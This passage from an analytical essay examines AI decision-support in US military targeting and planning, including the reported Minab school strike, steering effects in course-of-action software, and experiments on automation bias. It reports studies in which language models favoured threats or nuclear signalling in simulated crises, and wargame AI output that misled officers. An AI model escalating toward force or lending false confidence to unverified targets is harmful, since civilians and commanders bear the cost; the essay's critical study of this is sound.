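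It is uncertain whether other reviews took place. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it was inconceivable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but that nobody has established whether it vetted them.

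Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes another check that human reviewers would normally make in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can request a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images of the site. The weakness is that this comparison is the best way to notice a new wall, but it happens only after a person has noticed something. A reviewer looking at a single picture labeled "naval facility" has little reason to request one.

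Military lawyers also review targets, but according to Just Security, a legal review based on the Defense Intelligence Agency's classification would not have exposed the mistake. The approving commander may therefore have seen a target that intelligence staff, targeting officers and lawyers had all passed, although they all relied on the same database entry. Treating their approvals as independent would be the same error as counting one drone clip as three reports.

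Education probably has most to offer at this point in the chain. An officer trained to ask what each approval rested on could have discovered that there was only one piece of evidence, and that it was old. But the people who gave the reported warnings already knew enough, and the strike still went ahead. Officers also need practice in pressing objections with their superiors, and commanders need to know in advance what they must do when a file has an old date.

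### The missing civilian-harm staff

In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm. It called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks more closely before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. According to EconoTimes' summary of a later Bloomberg report, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike. The report linked this to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

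Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. That is plausible for Minab, because these specialists start by asking who uses a building, while a targeting officer starts from its value to the enemy. But it is far from certain, because even ten people would have had to choose which of the more than 1,000 targets on the first day's list to examine.

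A headquarters that made the same cuts without using AI would have had the same gap. No course could train one targeting officer to do the work of nine missing colleagues. At most, a well-taught commander might have noticed that nobody had assessed the risk to civilians and refused to approve the target until somebody did.

### The pace of the first day

US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, and the pace on the day they hit the school was roughly three times that. Accounts of the next few days differ. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, while The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 in "the first days".

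Reviewers' workload was growing before the war began. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on The Washington Post, reports that planners added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. Each location came with a large file, some of it years old. It is unclear whether the school was among the additions.

Speed is valuable for some tasks. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting threat intelligence to a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A missile battery can move or fire in 20 minutes, but the Minab school was at a fixed location, and analysts could have examined it in any week of the previous ten years. The rush therefore mattered at Minab mainly because the same reviewers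 had so many other targets to check.

If there had been only 100 targets on the first day, the reviewers would have had more time for each and might have found the school. But the site could easily have been among the 100, since the base next door was a lawful target and the navy was a priority. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to check that targets are legitimate, and that "mistakes will be made". Feldstein also thinks that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war continued even though Central Command's commander was telling Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites.

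There may have been one more chance to stop the strike after the first missile hit. The UN mission counted two missiles and Just Security three. According to Just Security, the principal moved pupils into an interior prayer room after the first impact and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone checked the result of the first strike before the next missile was on its way, or whether the plan allowed for a halt. Training could have helped at that point only if it did. In that case, an officer with current information and the authority to call a halt might have saved the children in the prayer room.

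### Two accounts of AI's part

Albergotti, writing in Semafor less than three weeks after the strike, blamed people, not AI. Bloomberg published its investigation in September and included too much trust in AI among the causes.

| | Semafor, March 2026 | Bloomberg, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign | People involved in the Pentagon's internal review |
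| How the school became a target | The compound was probably on a list that the US had compiled over decades | Military records had the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then included it among its recommended first-day targets |
| What went wrong | Analysts missed changes in satellite images, and missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database | Some Central Command staff put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations |
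| What must be true | Reviewers would have passed the site just as readily without Maven | Reviewers checked the site less carefully because Maven had recommended it |

The accounts agree that the mistake began in a record that people had failed to correct. They are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because people may have built the list and Maven may have drawn on it. Just Security raised this possibility in March, writing that if Maven took in the old codes without verifying them, the AI did not create the error but may have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence".

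Where the two accounts conflict, Bloomberg's deserves more weight because its sources worked on the review and had six more months of evidence. Albergotti wrote that AI at that time mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets, but Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended this fixed one. However, those sources are unnamed, and the inquiry they describe is unpublished. Reports also differ about Claude, the language model inside Maven. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

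Interviews alone can't establish that reviewers relied too heavily on Maven, because that depends on what they would have done without its recommendation. Maven's logs could come close to establishing it. They might show when the site entered the first-day list, whether the screen gave the age of the intelligence, and how long each reviewer spent on it. Investigators could compare how often reviewers rejected sites recommended by Maven with how often they rejected sites nominated by people. If the rejection rates and review times were similar, Semafor's account would be more plausible. David Petraeus, the retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision at Minab, which is compatible with both accounts.

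None of this evidence is public. A person briefed on the preliminary assessment told CBS News that it found the US was "likely" responsible, had not meant to hit a school and may have used dated intelligence. Central Command's Admiral Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us." In October Representative Jason Crow asked the Pentagon when it would release the results. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. O'Connor found after that date that the results were still unreleased.

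### What the law required of the people who checked

The laws of war require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Just Security largely agrees. The building was a fixed target, commercially available satellite images showed its conversion, and planners had time.

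Writers disagree more about whether the strike broke the rule against attacking civilian objects. *The Iranian School Strike* (Opinio Juris, 2026) casts doubt on whether it did if planners honestly mistook the school for part of the base. But in September the UN mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target, and a war crime. Rona (2026), who reports this conclusion in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

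Just Security thought a war-crimes conviction unlikely because nobody in the chain of command appeared to know that the building was a school, and there was no evidence that commanders had received a specific warning. It considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge because that does not require intent. CNN's report about bypassed warnings, which came four months later, only partly weakens the case against a war-crimes conviction, since a warning that the files on Iran are years out of date is different from a warning that one building is full of children. Just Security leaves the duty to verify a target with people, including the officer who approves it, whatever software proposed it.

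### An older fault, and Central Command's changes

American forces made similar mistakes before they had this kind of software. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Larry Lewis, who founded a centre on AI and autonomy at the Center for Naval Analyses and has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine decides.

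Minab fits this well because at almost every step the wrong assumption came from people, and AI reportedly passed it on faster and made it look better supported. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

Central Command has since worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir on dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a September summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also brought more open-source information into targeting and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

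AI may have played a part in the failure, and the response was to use more AI. The details of the case give that response some support. Software can do the dull work of comparing old images with new ones and looking up buildings online for every target on a list. People had years to make these checks at Minab and either did not make them or did not act on what they found.

The changes leave some of the old chain in place. Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases, so a wrong code stays there for the next user until a person changes it. Somebody must also have time to investigate each flag, and an officer in a hurry may treat a target without a flag as cleared. No public test appears to have measured how many schools the new checks would find. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit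 after grave civilian harm, so another disaster would not automatically force a halt to find out why the checks had failed.

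## Checking the options that AI proposes

A brigade with an accurate picture of the far bank still has to decide how to cross the river. Software can now draft plans, test them in simulation and recommend one. In doing so, it can determine which plans the commander is offered, which one comes first, what the descriptions emphasise and how much each aim counts.

### From an order to a recommended plan

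In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe how the whole process could work. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its defence research agency. Their paper presents a design and does not test a working system. It relies on published doctrine because armed forces keep the details of real systems secret.

In this design, a language model reads the order from the higher headquarters and extracts the stated tasks, the implied tasks, and constraints such as a river in the way. Other models map the enemy, with solid lines for units that sensors have detected and dashed lines for units whose positions the software has estimated from enemy doctrine and the terrain. The system generates candidate plans from this map, the available routes and the brigade's forces. It then simulates each plan against the enemy's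 most likely plan, compares the results by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends a plan.

Every step can exclude a good plan. If the language model misses an implied task, such as keeping a bridge usable for the supply trucks that follow, the system may never generate a plan that protects the bridge. A plan that beats the enemy's most likely response may still fail against the second most likely. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested this with COA-Bench, a set of 50 invented scenarios. The plans won 92 per cent of simulated fights when the enemy had one randomly drawn response, and 82 per cent when the enemy could draw eight and use the best. These battles are highly simplified, so the percentages don't carry over to real ones, but a staff should still ask how many enemy responses the software tried.

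Park and colleagues write that, given the right data, current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action. That can only be true of combinations of things in the data, such as routes, units and enemy positions. The system will not propose a short truce to let the townspeople leave unless somebody has included truces as an option.

Language models can also skip most of these steps. *COA-GPT*, a research system described in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), takes a mission in words or images and returns plans within seconds. *IFPV* (2026) criticises many language-model systems for focusing on the broad story of a battle and neglecting whether units and weapons could physically do what the plan requires. It proposes running each plan through a detailed simulation and feeding the results back.

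### Options that never reach the commander

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed list of options can hide the answer a model would otherwise give. The researchers gave eight language models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, each with a short list of answers. In the arms-control scenarios, the models could recommend only cooperating or not cooperating. When the researchers reran a sample with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

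Most of the missing answers were less dramatic than that. Across all four subjects, 40 responses proposed something new. For 28 of them, at least one of two expert reviewers matched the proposal to the answer the same model usually gave from the menu. A short menu may leave out the conditions attached to a plan more often than it leaves out the whole idea. Those conditions can still matter a great deal, for example when an order to cross at a ford should apply only if it doesn't rain.

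A commander can suspect that an option is missing when the plans differ in detail but share their main assumption. For example, three crossing plans that all start on Tuesday leave out the option of waiting.

### Order, defaults and wording

A list looks like a ranking even when the software has sorted it by name. The simplest check is to reverse the list and see whether the favourite changes. The same check works when a staff asks a model to rank plans that officers wrote. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the answers every time they asked models a question. In the crisis questions, order barely mattered: the models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. But in the arms-control questions, Meta's Llama chose whichever answer came second 65 per cent of the time.

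A default is the option that takes effect if nobody does anything. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites American retirement plans, where participation rose from 49 to 86 per cent after the plans began enrolling new employees automatically, although anyone could still opt out. In a headquarters, the default might be a weapon that the software has already selected or a route copied from last week's plan. Officers can spot a default by noticing that an option takes no clicks or that the same choice appears in plan after plan.

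Models follow defaults as well. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that the wording of a suggested value strongly affected how closely models followed it in games about cooperation. They followed it more closely when it was worded as an instruction and less closely when it was worded as a permission. An officer who types "start from last week's route" may therefore get a plan much closer to last week's than an officer who types "you may use last week's route". The commander then sees the plan without the prompt that produced it.

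In a classic study published in 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that wording can change which option people choose. They described a disease threatening 600 people and asked participants to choose between a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. When the certain option was "200 people will be saved", 72 per cent chose it. When it was "400 people will die", only 22 per cent did. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tried the problem on an AI decision model called Jev, whose choice of the certain option fell only from 100 to 97 per cent, although the probabilities it reported alongside its choices shifted strongly. Even a model whose choices barely change with wording can describe an option in a way that changes what the reader chooses.

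A 2025 experiment varied the wording of military scenarios. Each of 274 undergraduates in the southern United States read about either a strike on a militant leader in an apartment block or the clearing of explosives from a village. Some read the scenario only in military jargon, while others also read a version that an AI tool had simplified. The scenarios described the outcome as either a 50 per cent chance of success or the equivalent 50 per cent chance of failure.

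Students rated military action as more desirable when they read about success than when they read about failure (6.43 against 5.88). The difference was somewhat larger between AI-simplified text (6.48) and jargon (5.74). Neither reading about success nor reading the simplified text changed how many students chose to take action, and the simplified text did not measurably improve their comprehension. Plain language may make military action more appealing without helping readers understand it better. However, the students who got the simplified text had also read the jargon, so the extra reading could explain part of the effect. The students were also not officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

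One sign of this kind of steering is that the software describes one plan by its survivors and another by its losses, so someone has to rewrite both in the same terms. Another is that a plan looks more attractive after a summary that added no facts.

### Weights that decide the winner

Suppose the software scores three crossing plans from 0 to 10 on speed, the safety of the brigade's own forces and the protection of civilians. Plan A is a daylight assault on the bridge, through the town. Plan B is a night crossing at the ford, and plan C is a slower crossing upstream. The software multiplies each score by a weight for how much that aim matters, then adds the results. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and plan A scores 9, 6 and 3, its total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.9.

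| Plan | Speed | Safety of own forces | Protection of civilians | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

The ranking is A, B, C when speed has the largest weight and C, B, A when protecting civilians does, although no fact about the river, the enemy or the town has changed. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, plan B wins with a score of 6.6, ahead of C at 6.4 and A at 6.3. Whoever sets the weight for protecting civilians can therefore make any of the three plans win by moving it between 0.2 and 0.4.

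A small lead of one plan over another means little, because the scores are estimates. In the last column, plan C is ahead of plan B by 0.1. If an analyst lowered C's score for civilians from 8 to 7, its total would fall to 6.4 and plan B would rank first.

Adding scores also lets a high score on one aim make up for a low score on another. With the weights that favour speed, a plan that scored 10 for speed, 10 for the safety of its own forces and 0 for civilians would total 8.0 and beat all three plans. If a commander would never accept such a plan, the software needs a rule that removes it before adding the scores, such as a minimum score for civilians.

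Real planning software can contain formulas like this. The default formula in COA-Bench, a research tool, multiplies effectiveness by 0.5, then subtracts 0.3 times the cost and 0.2 times the risk. It has no separate term for civilians, although one of the benchmark's five scenario types is a humanitarian evacuation. Anyone can read this formula, which may not be true of the formula in a commercial product. Vidra and colleagues also tried a second rule for choosing the opposing side's plan, which gave credit for following military doctrine. It picked a different plan in 56 per cent of the scenarios.

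Two signs of hidden weights are a total without its component scores and a ranking that stays the same when the commander's priorities change. While building COA-Bench, Vidra and colleagues discovered that one of their own settings, meant to change how a scenario was framed, had no effect because the program stored it but never used it. A headquarters' software could have the same fault in a box labelled "commander's priorities". An officer can check by entering an extreme priority and seeing whether the ranking changes.

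### Drafted orders and countdowns

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) opens with a fictional scene in an American command post in Europe. An AI system reports hostile drones over the Baltics with 98.7 per cent confidence and recommends shooting them down. The officer on duty tries to reach troops who could confirm the report, but someone is jamming the radios. Another program then fills the screen with strike orders it has already drafted, and a 60-second countdown begins.

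The drafted orders influence the choice because they change how much work each option takes. If the orders for plan A are ready to send and those for plan B would take two hours to write, a tired staff has a reason to prefer A that is unrelated to the river. A staff can spot this problem when one option is much more finished than the others. Drafting orders early can still be good planning, and staffs did it long before AI. It is fairest to bring the orders for every plan still under consideration to the same stage.

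A deadline may be real, as when a missile launcher is about to move, or it may be a number that a programmer chose. An officer can tell which it is by asking what will happen when the timer reaches zero. In the story, the system also displays a warning that delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent a minute, without showing where the number comes from.

Deadlines may also change what a model recommends. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which language models played the leaders of rival states, and scored their actions on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 typically peaked at 175 (nuclear posturing) in games without a deadline and at 900 in games with one. Its share of wins rose from none to 75 per cent when there was a deadline. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully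 separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Even so, a staff that puts a time limit in its request should repeat the request without it and compare the answers.

### Two exercises at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf also describe two real exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. According to the article, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

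On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific. The organisers discouraged one team from using AI at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the AI tool Donovan for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. About thirty minutes into play, the team realised the plan would not work, yet one member still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the plan anchored the team's thinking, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

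On 1 July, Army strategists on a basic course worked out an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that students had stopped addressing Taiwan in this exercise after it dropped out of the news. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and the AI model, Donovan, had not raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model failed to broaden the discussion, which is one of the main things people hope AI will do.

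These are anecdotes, as the article says. There was no comparison team without AI, and human planners also overlook resources and cling to first drafts. GPT-4o was already an old model at the time, and much stronger ones have since replaced it. The two stories also give conflicting evidence on anchoring. In the cyber-attack exercise, the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation, so they did not anchor on it.

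### Whether a model can propose something new

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from the Taiwan discussion. They argue that generative AI can only extend patterns from its training data, so it cannot make the inferences that an unprecedented situation requires. They write that such models "by design, will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances".

Results from 2026 are strong evidence that a model trained on existing knowledge can still produce something new. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for eighty years, so the model could not have found the answer in its training data. Someone also used an AI model to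 find a counterexample to another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao, who wrote about the counterexample in July, thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it.

Donovan's failure to mention Taiwan unprompted is not good evidence for the claim. Taiwan is one of the most common subjects in writing about America and China, so a model trained on that writing would not need imagination to bring it up.

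The mathematical results do not establish that a planning tool will identify a consideration that everyone in the room has missed. A mathematical conjecture is a precise question whose answer mathematicians can check, but commanders often face problems where nobody has asked the right question, and a plan may be testable only in battle. Staffs can test whether a tool identifies missing considerations by removing an important fact from a scenario and seeing whether the tool flags the omission.

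### Whether models lean towards force

Several studies have found that language models often choose threats or force in simulated crises. In Payne's games, at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as alerts or posturing, in every game. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but they never chose one, even when losing. Their most accommodating move was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 per cent of their actions. But these games had a winner and a loser, and the models played the leaders rather than advising them. A model asked to advise a cautious government might behave differently.

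Jensen and colleagues asked AI models for recommendations instead, and collected about 380,000 answers. In their crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in between 8 per cent of answers (Baidu's ERNIE) and 23 per cent (GLM, another Chinese model). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose a strike in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Google's Gemini chose both "no escalation" (58 per cent of its answers) and a nuclear strike more often than any other model. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model almost always answered no.

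These figures do not establish that models are more warlike than people, because the researchers did not test human experts on the same scenarios. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a wargame between the US and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models it tested are now very old. Even the models in the 2026 studies, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available.

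The models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier test of foreign-policy advice, found that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. The two tests used different models and measured different things, so a staff cannot assume that a bias found in one model will appear in another, which may even have the opposite bias.

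Asking again could also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. An officer who asks once sees one of these answers with a confident explanation, and cannot tell that the next might have been very different. Asking five times takes a minute and exposes this inconsistency, but it does not catch a model that gives the same bad advice every time.

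Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that alarm about escalation by these models is premature because users can reduce the escalation themselves. They ran a wargame in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries for fourteen days. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48 per cent. Telling the model to think about ways to reduce tension before acting cut it by 57 per cent.

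The result is useful, but it comes from one small model and ten runs of each version. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so the experiment does not show whether the calmer advice was better. It also raises a concern. If one added instruction can more than halve the escalation in a model's advice, whoever writes the instructions has a great deal of influence over the options, and the commander may never see those instructions.

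### Whether shared models make plans alike

If many headquarters plan with the same model, an enemy who has seen one river crossing may be able to predict the next. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, argues that language models favour common patterns and can make their users' language, perspectives and reasoning more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that, on a reading task, models agreed with each other several times more than with human readers. If that holds for plans, asking a second model will add less variety than asking a second officer.

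However, Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs that people submitted to competitions on the website Kaggle as AI assistants spread. The code became more alike in its wording, but Burtch found no sign that the approaches to the problems did. Plans that read alike may therefore still contain different ideas.

AI models can disagree a good deal, depending on the subject. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models gave significantly different patterns of answers. No pair differed significantly on whether to build nuclear weapons. A second model may therefore be worth consulting on how to respond to an attack but add almost nothing on another subject.

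How much agreement is too much is also hard to judge. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that this depends on how much agreement a researcher expects from independent sources. If only one bridge can carry tanks, ten independent staffs will all choose it, and their agreement is not a sign of shared bias. None of this research examined real military plans. An armed force could do so by giving twenty staffs the same problem, half of them with the same AI tool, and counting the different main ideas each half produces.

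### The case for more machine-made options

Human staffs often give their commander few real options. They work under time pressure, and a staff that already has a favourite may write two weak alternatives just to reach the required three. Supporters of AI planning argue that a machine can search a far wider range of options and does not start with a favourite.

The US Air Force has tested this in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Air University's *Air Force Experiments with AI Boosts Battle Management Speed Accuracy* reports that the tools were about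 as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent.

Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that in the third experiment 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable, against 48 per cent of the plans that people made. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. One participant had only two years' training. The company with the best tool reworked all the briefing material so that its software could read it. The figures compare the best of several tools with the human planners as a whole, and we don't know how the best human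 team did. Still, planners in a war also face unfamiliar problems and fatigue, and Ohlund noted that people forgot parts of the briefing while the computer did not.

A wider search can produce more options than an officer has time to read. In the second experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the options for a single problem. Software will therefore have to choose which few the officer sees, which makes its weights matter even more. COA-Bench suggests that the useful number may be small. On average, only about two of every eight candidate plans remained after a test removed any plan that another one beat or equalled on every measure.

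An academic article on decisions to go to war makes another argument for AI, proposing that it should sharpen commanders' intuition instead of replacing it. The article builds on an interview study of 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, which concluded that they rely on professional judgement, discretion and intuition when they plan. Software could weigh terrain, weather, forces and civilians together, which is more than a tired person can hold in mind, and rank the plans that fit. It could also draw diagrams that help a commander picture how an operation might unfold. Wearable sensors could warn commanders when they are too exhausted to decide well.

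The first of those proposals would narrow the options. The US Army already tells commanders who are very short of time to have their staff develop a single plan, which the commander often chooses by instinct. Looking at a ranked list first could well help a commander who would otherwise choose by instinct alone. The article leaves readers to weigh the benefits of such systems against the risks, so it does not recommend using them.

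AI may also suggest an option that people would not have thought of. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), people facing a personal decision met AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system added a third option of its own, consideration of alternatives beyond people's original ones rose more than sevenfold. This supports the hope that AI can help people look beyond the options they started with. It also shows how readily people take up an option because a machine offered it, regardless of its merit.

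*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can challenge a group's habits. In the study, 138 groups of three people met in an online chat to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person held some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by sharing them. The AI system did not have the answer. Military staffs face the same difficulty when only the supply officer knows about the fuel and only the engineer knows about the ford.

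In two-thirds of the groups, a language model followed the chat. It summarised the discussion, prompted people who had gone quiet and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. Groups with the model chose the right candidate 57 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for groups without it. When the model addressed the whole group, people also shared more of the facts that only they knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

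The experiment did not separate the three kinds of help, so the summaries may account for most of the effect. The groups were strangers of equal standing, and the experiment compared the AI facilitator with no facilitator, not with a good human chief of staff. A captain who has stayed quiet because the colonel likes plan A may still not speak up when a chatbot asks. But a headquarters could try such a facilitator cheaply, and one that doesn't score or rank the plans has fewer ways to steer the choice than a planning tool does.

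## How people respond to machine advice: the experiments

To measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion, researchers need a task with a known answer and advice that is deliberately wrong some of the time. Few experiments with military participants meet both conditions. The results also appear to conflict. Some people followed machines too readily, some trusted them less than human advisers, and some seemed to ignore them.

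### Identifying aircraft at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The cadets took part in May 2025. The civilians had answered a 2022 survey in nine countries, and the researchers included only those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants judged whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They first completed five practice rounds with immediate feedback and no time limit. In the ten real rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds per round.

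In eight of the nine conditions, a "team member" gave advice after the participant's first answer, and the participant could keep that answer or change it. In the ninth, there was no advice and the first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. It randomly assigned both the description and whether the advice was right.

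The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds. In the harder rounds, the picture could hide one of the three features completely, so participants could not check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

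The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, but the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often.

### What the percentages count

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, so they understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. About half of the cadets' 516 trials, or 258, should have had wrong advice. The cadets' 20 mistakes are about 8 per cent of those 258 trials. The same calculation for the civilians gives about 18 per cent.

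The adjusted figures of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians use this smaller denominator. They come from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, which also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

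The figures for rejecting right advice are harder to interpret, because they probably include cadets who were right from the start. A cadet who answers "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and keeps it has not rejected anything. If about 258 of the cadets' trials had right advice, 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned it down almost nine times in ten, which would be strange for people who had answered 77 per cent of the practice questions correctly. The number of trials also supports this explanation. With AI advice in four conditions out of nine, 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each would produce about 524 trials. That is close to the 516 in the table, so the table seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the AI's answer differed from the cadet's.

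Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The published counts don't establish this, because they don't show how often people refused a correction they needed. The researchers acknowledge that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine. The adviser was also right only half the time, no better than chance, so ignoring it would not have hurt a participant's results on average, though participants had no way of knowing that.

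The result for wrong advice is more robust, but it may reflect how readily people take advice in general, not just from machines. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often when the advice came from an AI than when it came from a human analyst.

### Whether education made the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helped. All cadets there study military technology and responsible use of AI, and they expect to use such tools in combat. Consistent with this explanation, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Checking how well a tool has been tested is a good habit for an officer, even though in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

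But the groups were also surveyed three years apart, and ChatGPT spread around the world in between. The researchers reply that recognising a wing shape does not depend on knowing about technology. That is true of a person's first answer, but their willingness to change it because an AI disagrees could well have shifted over those years.

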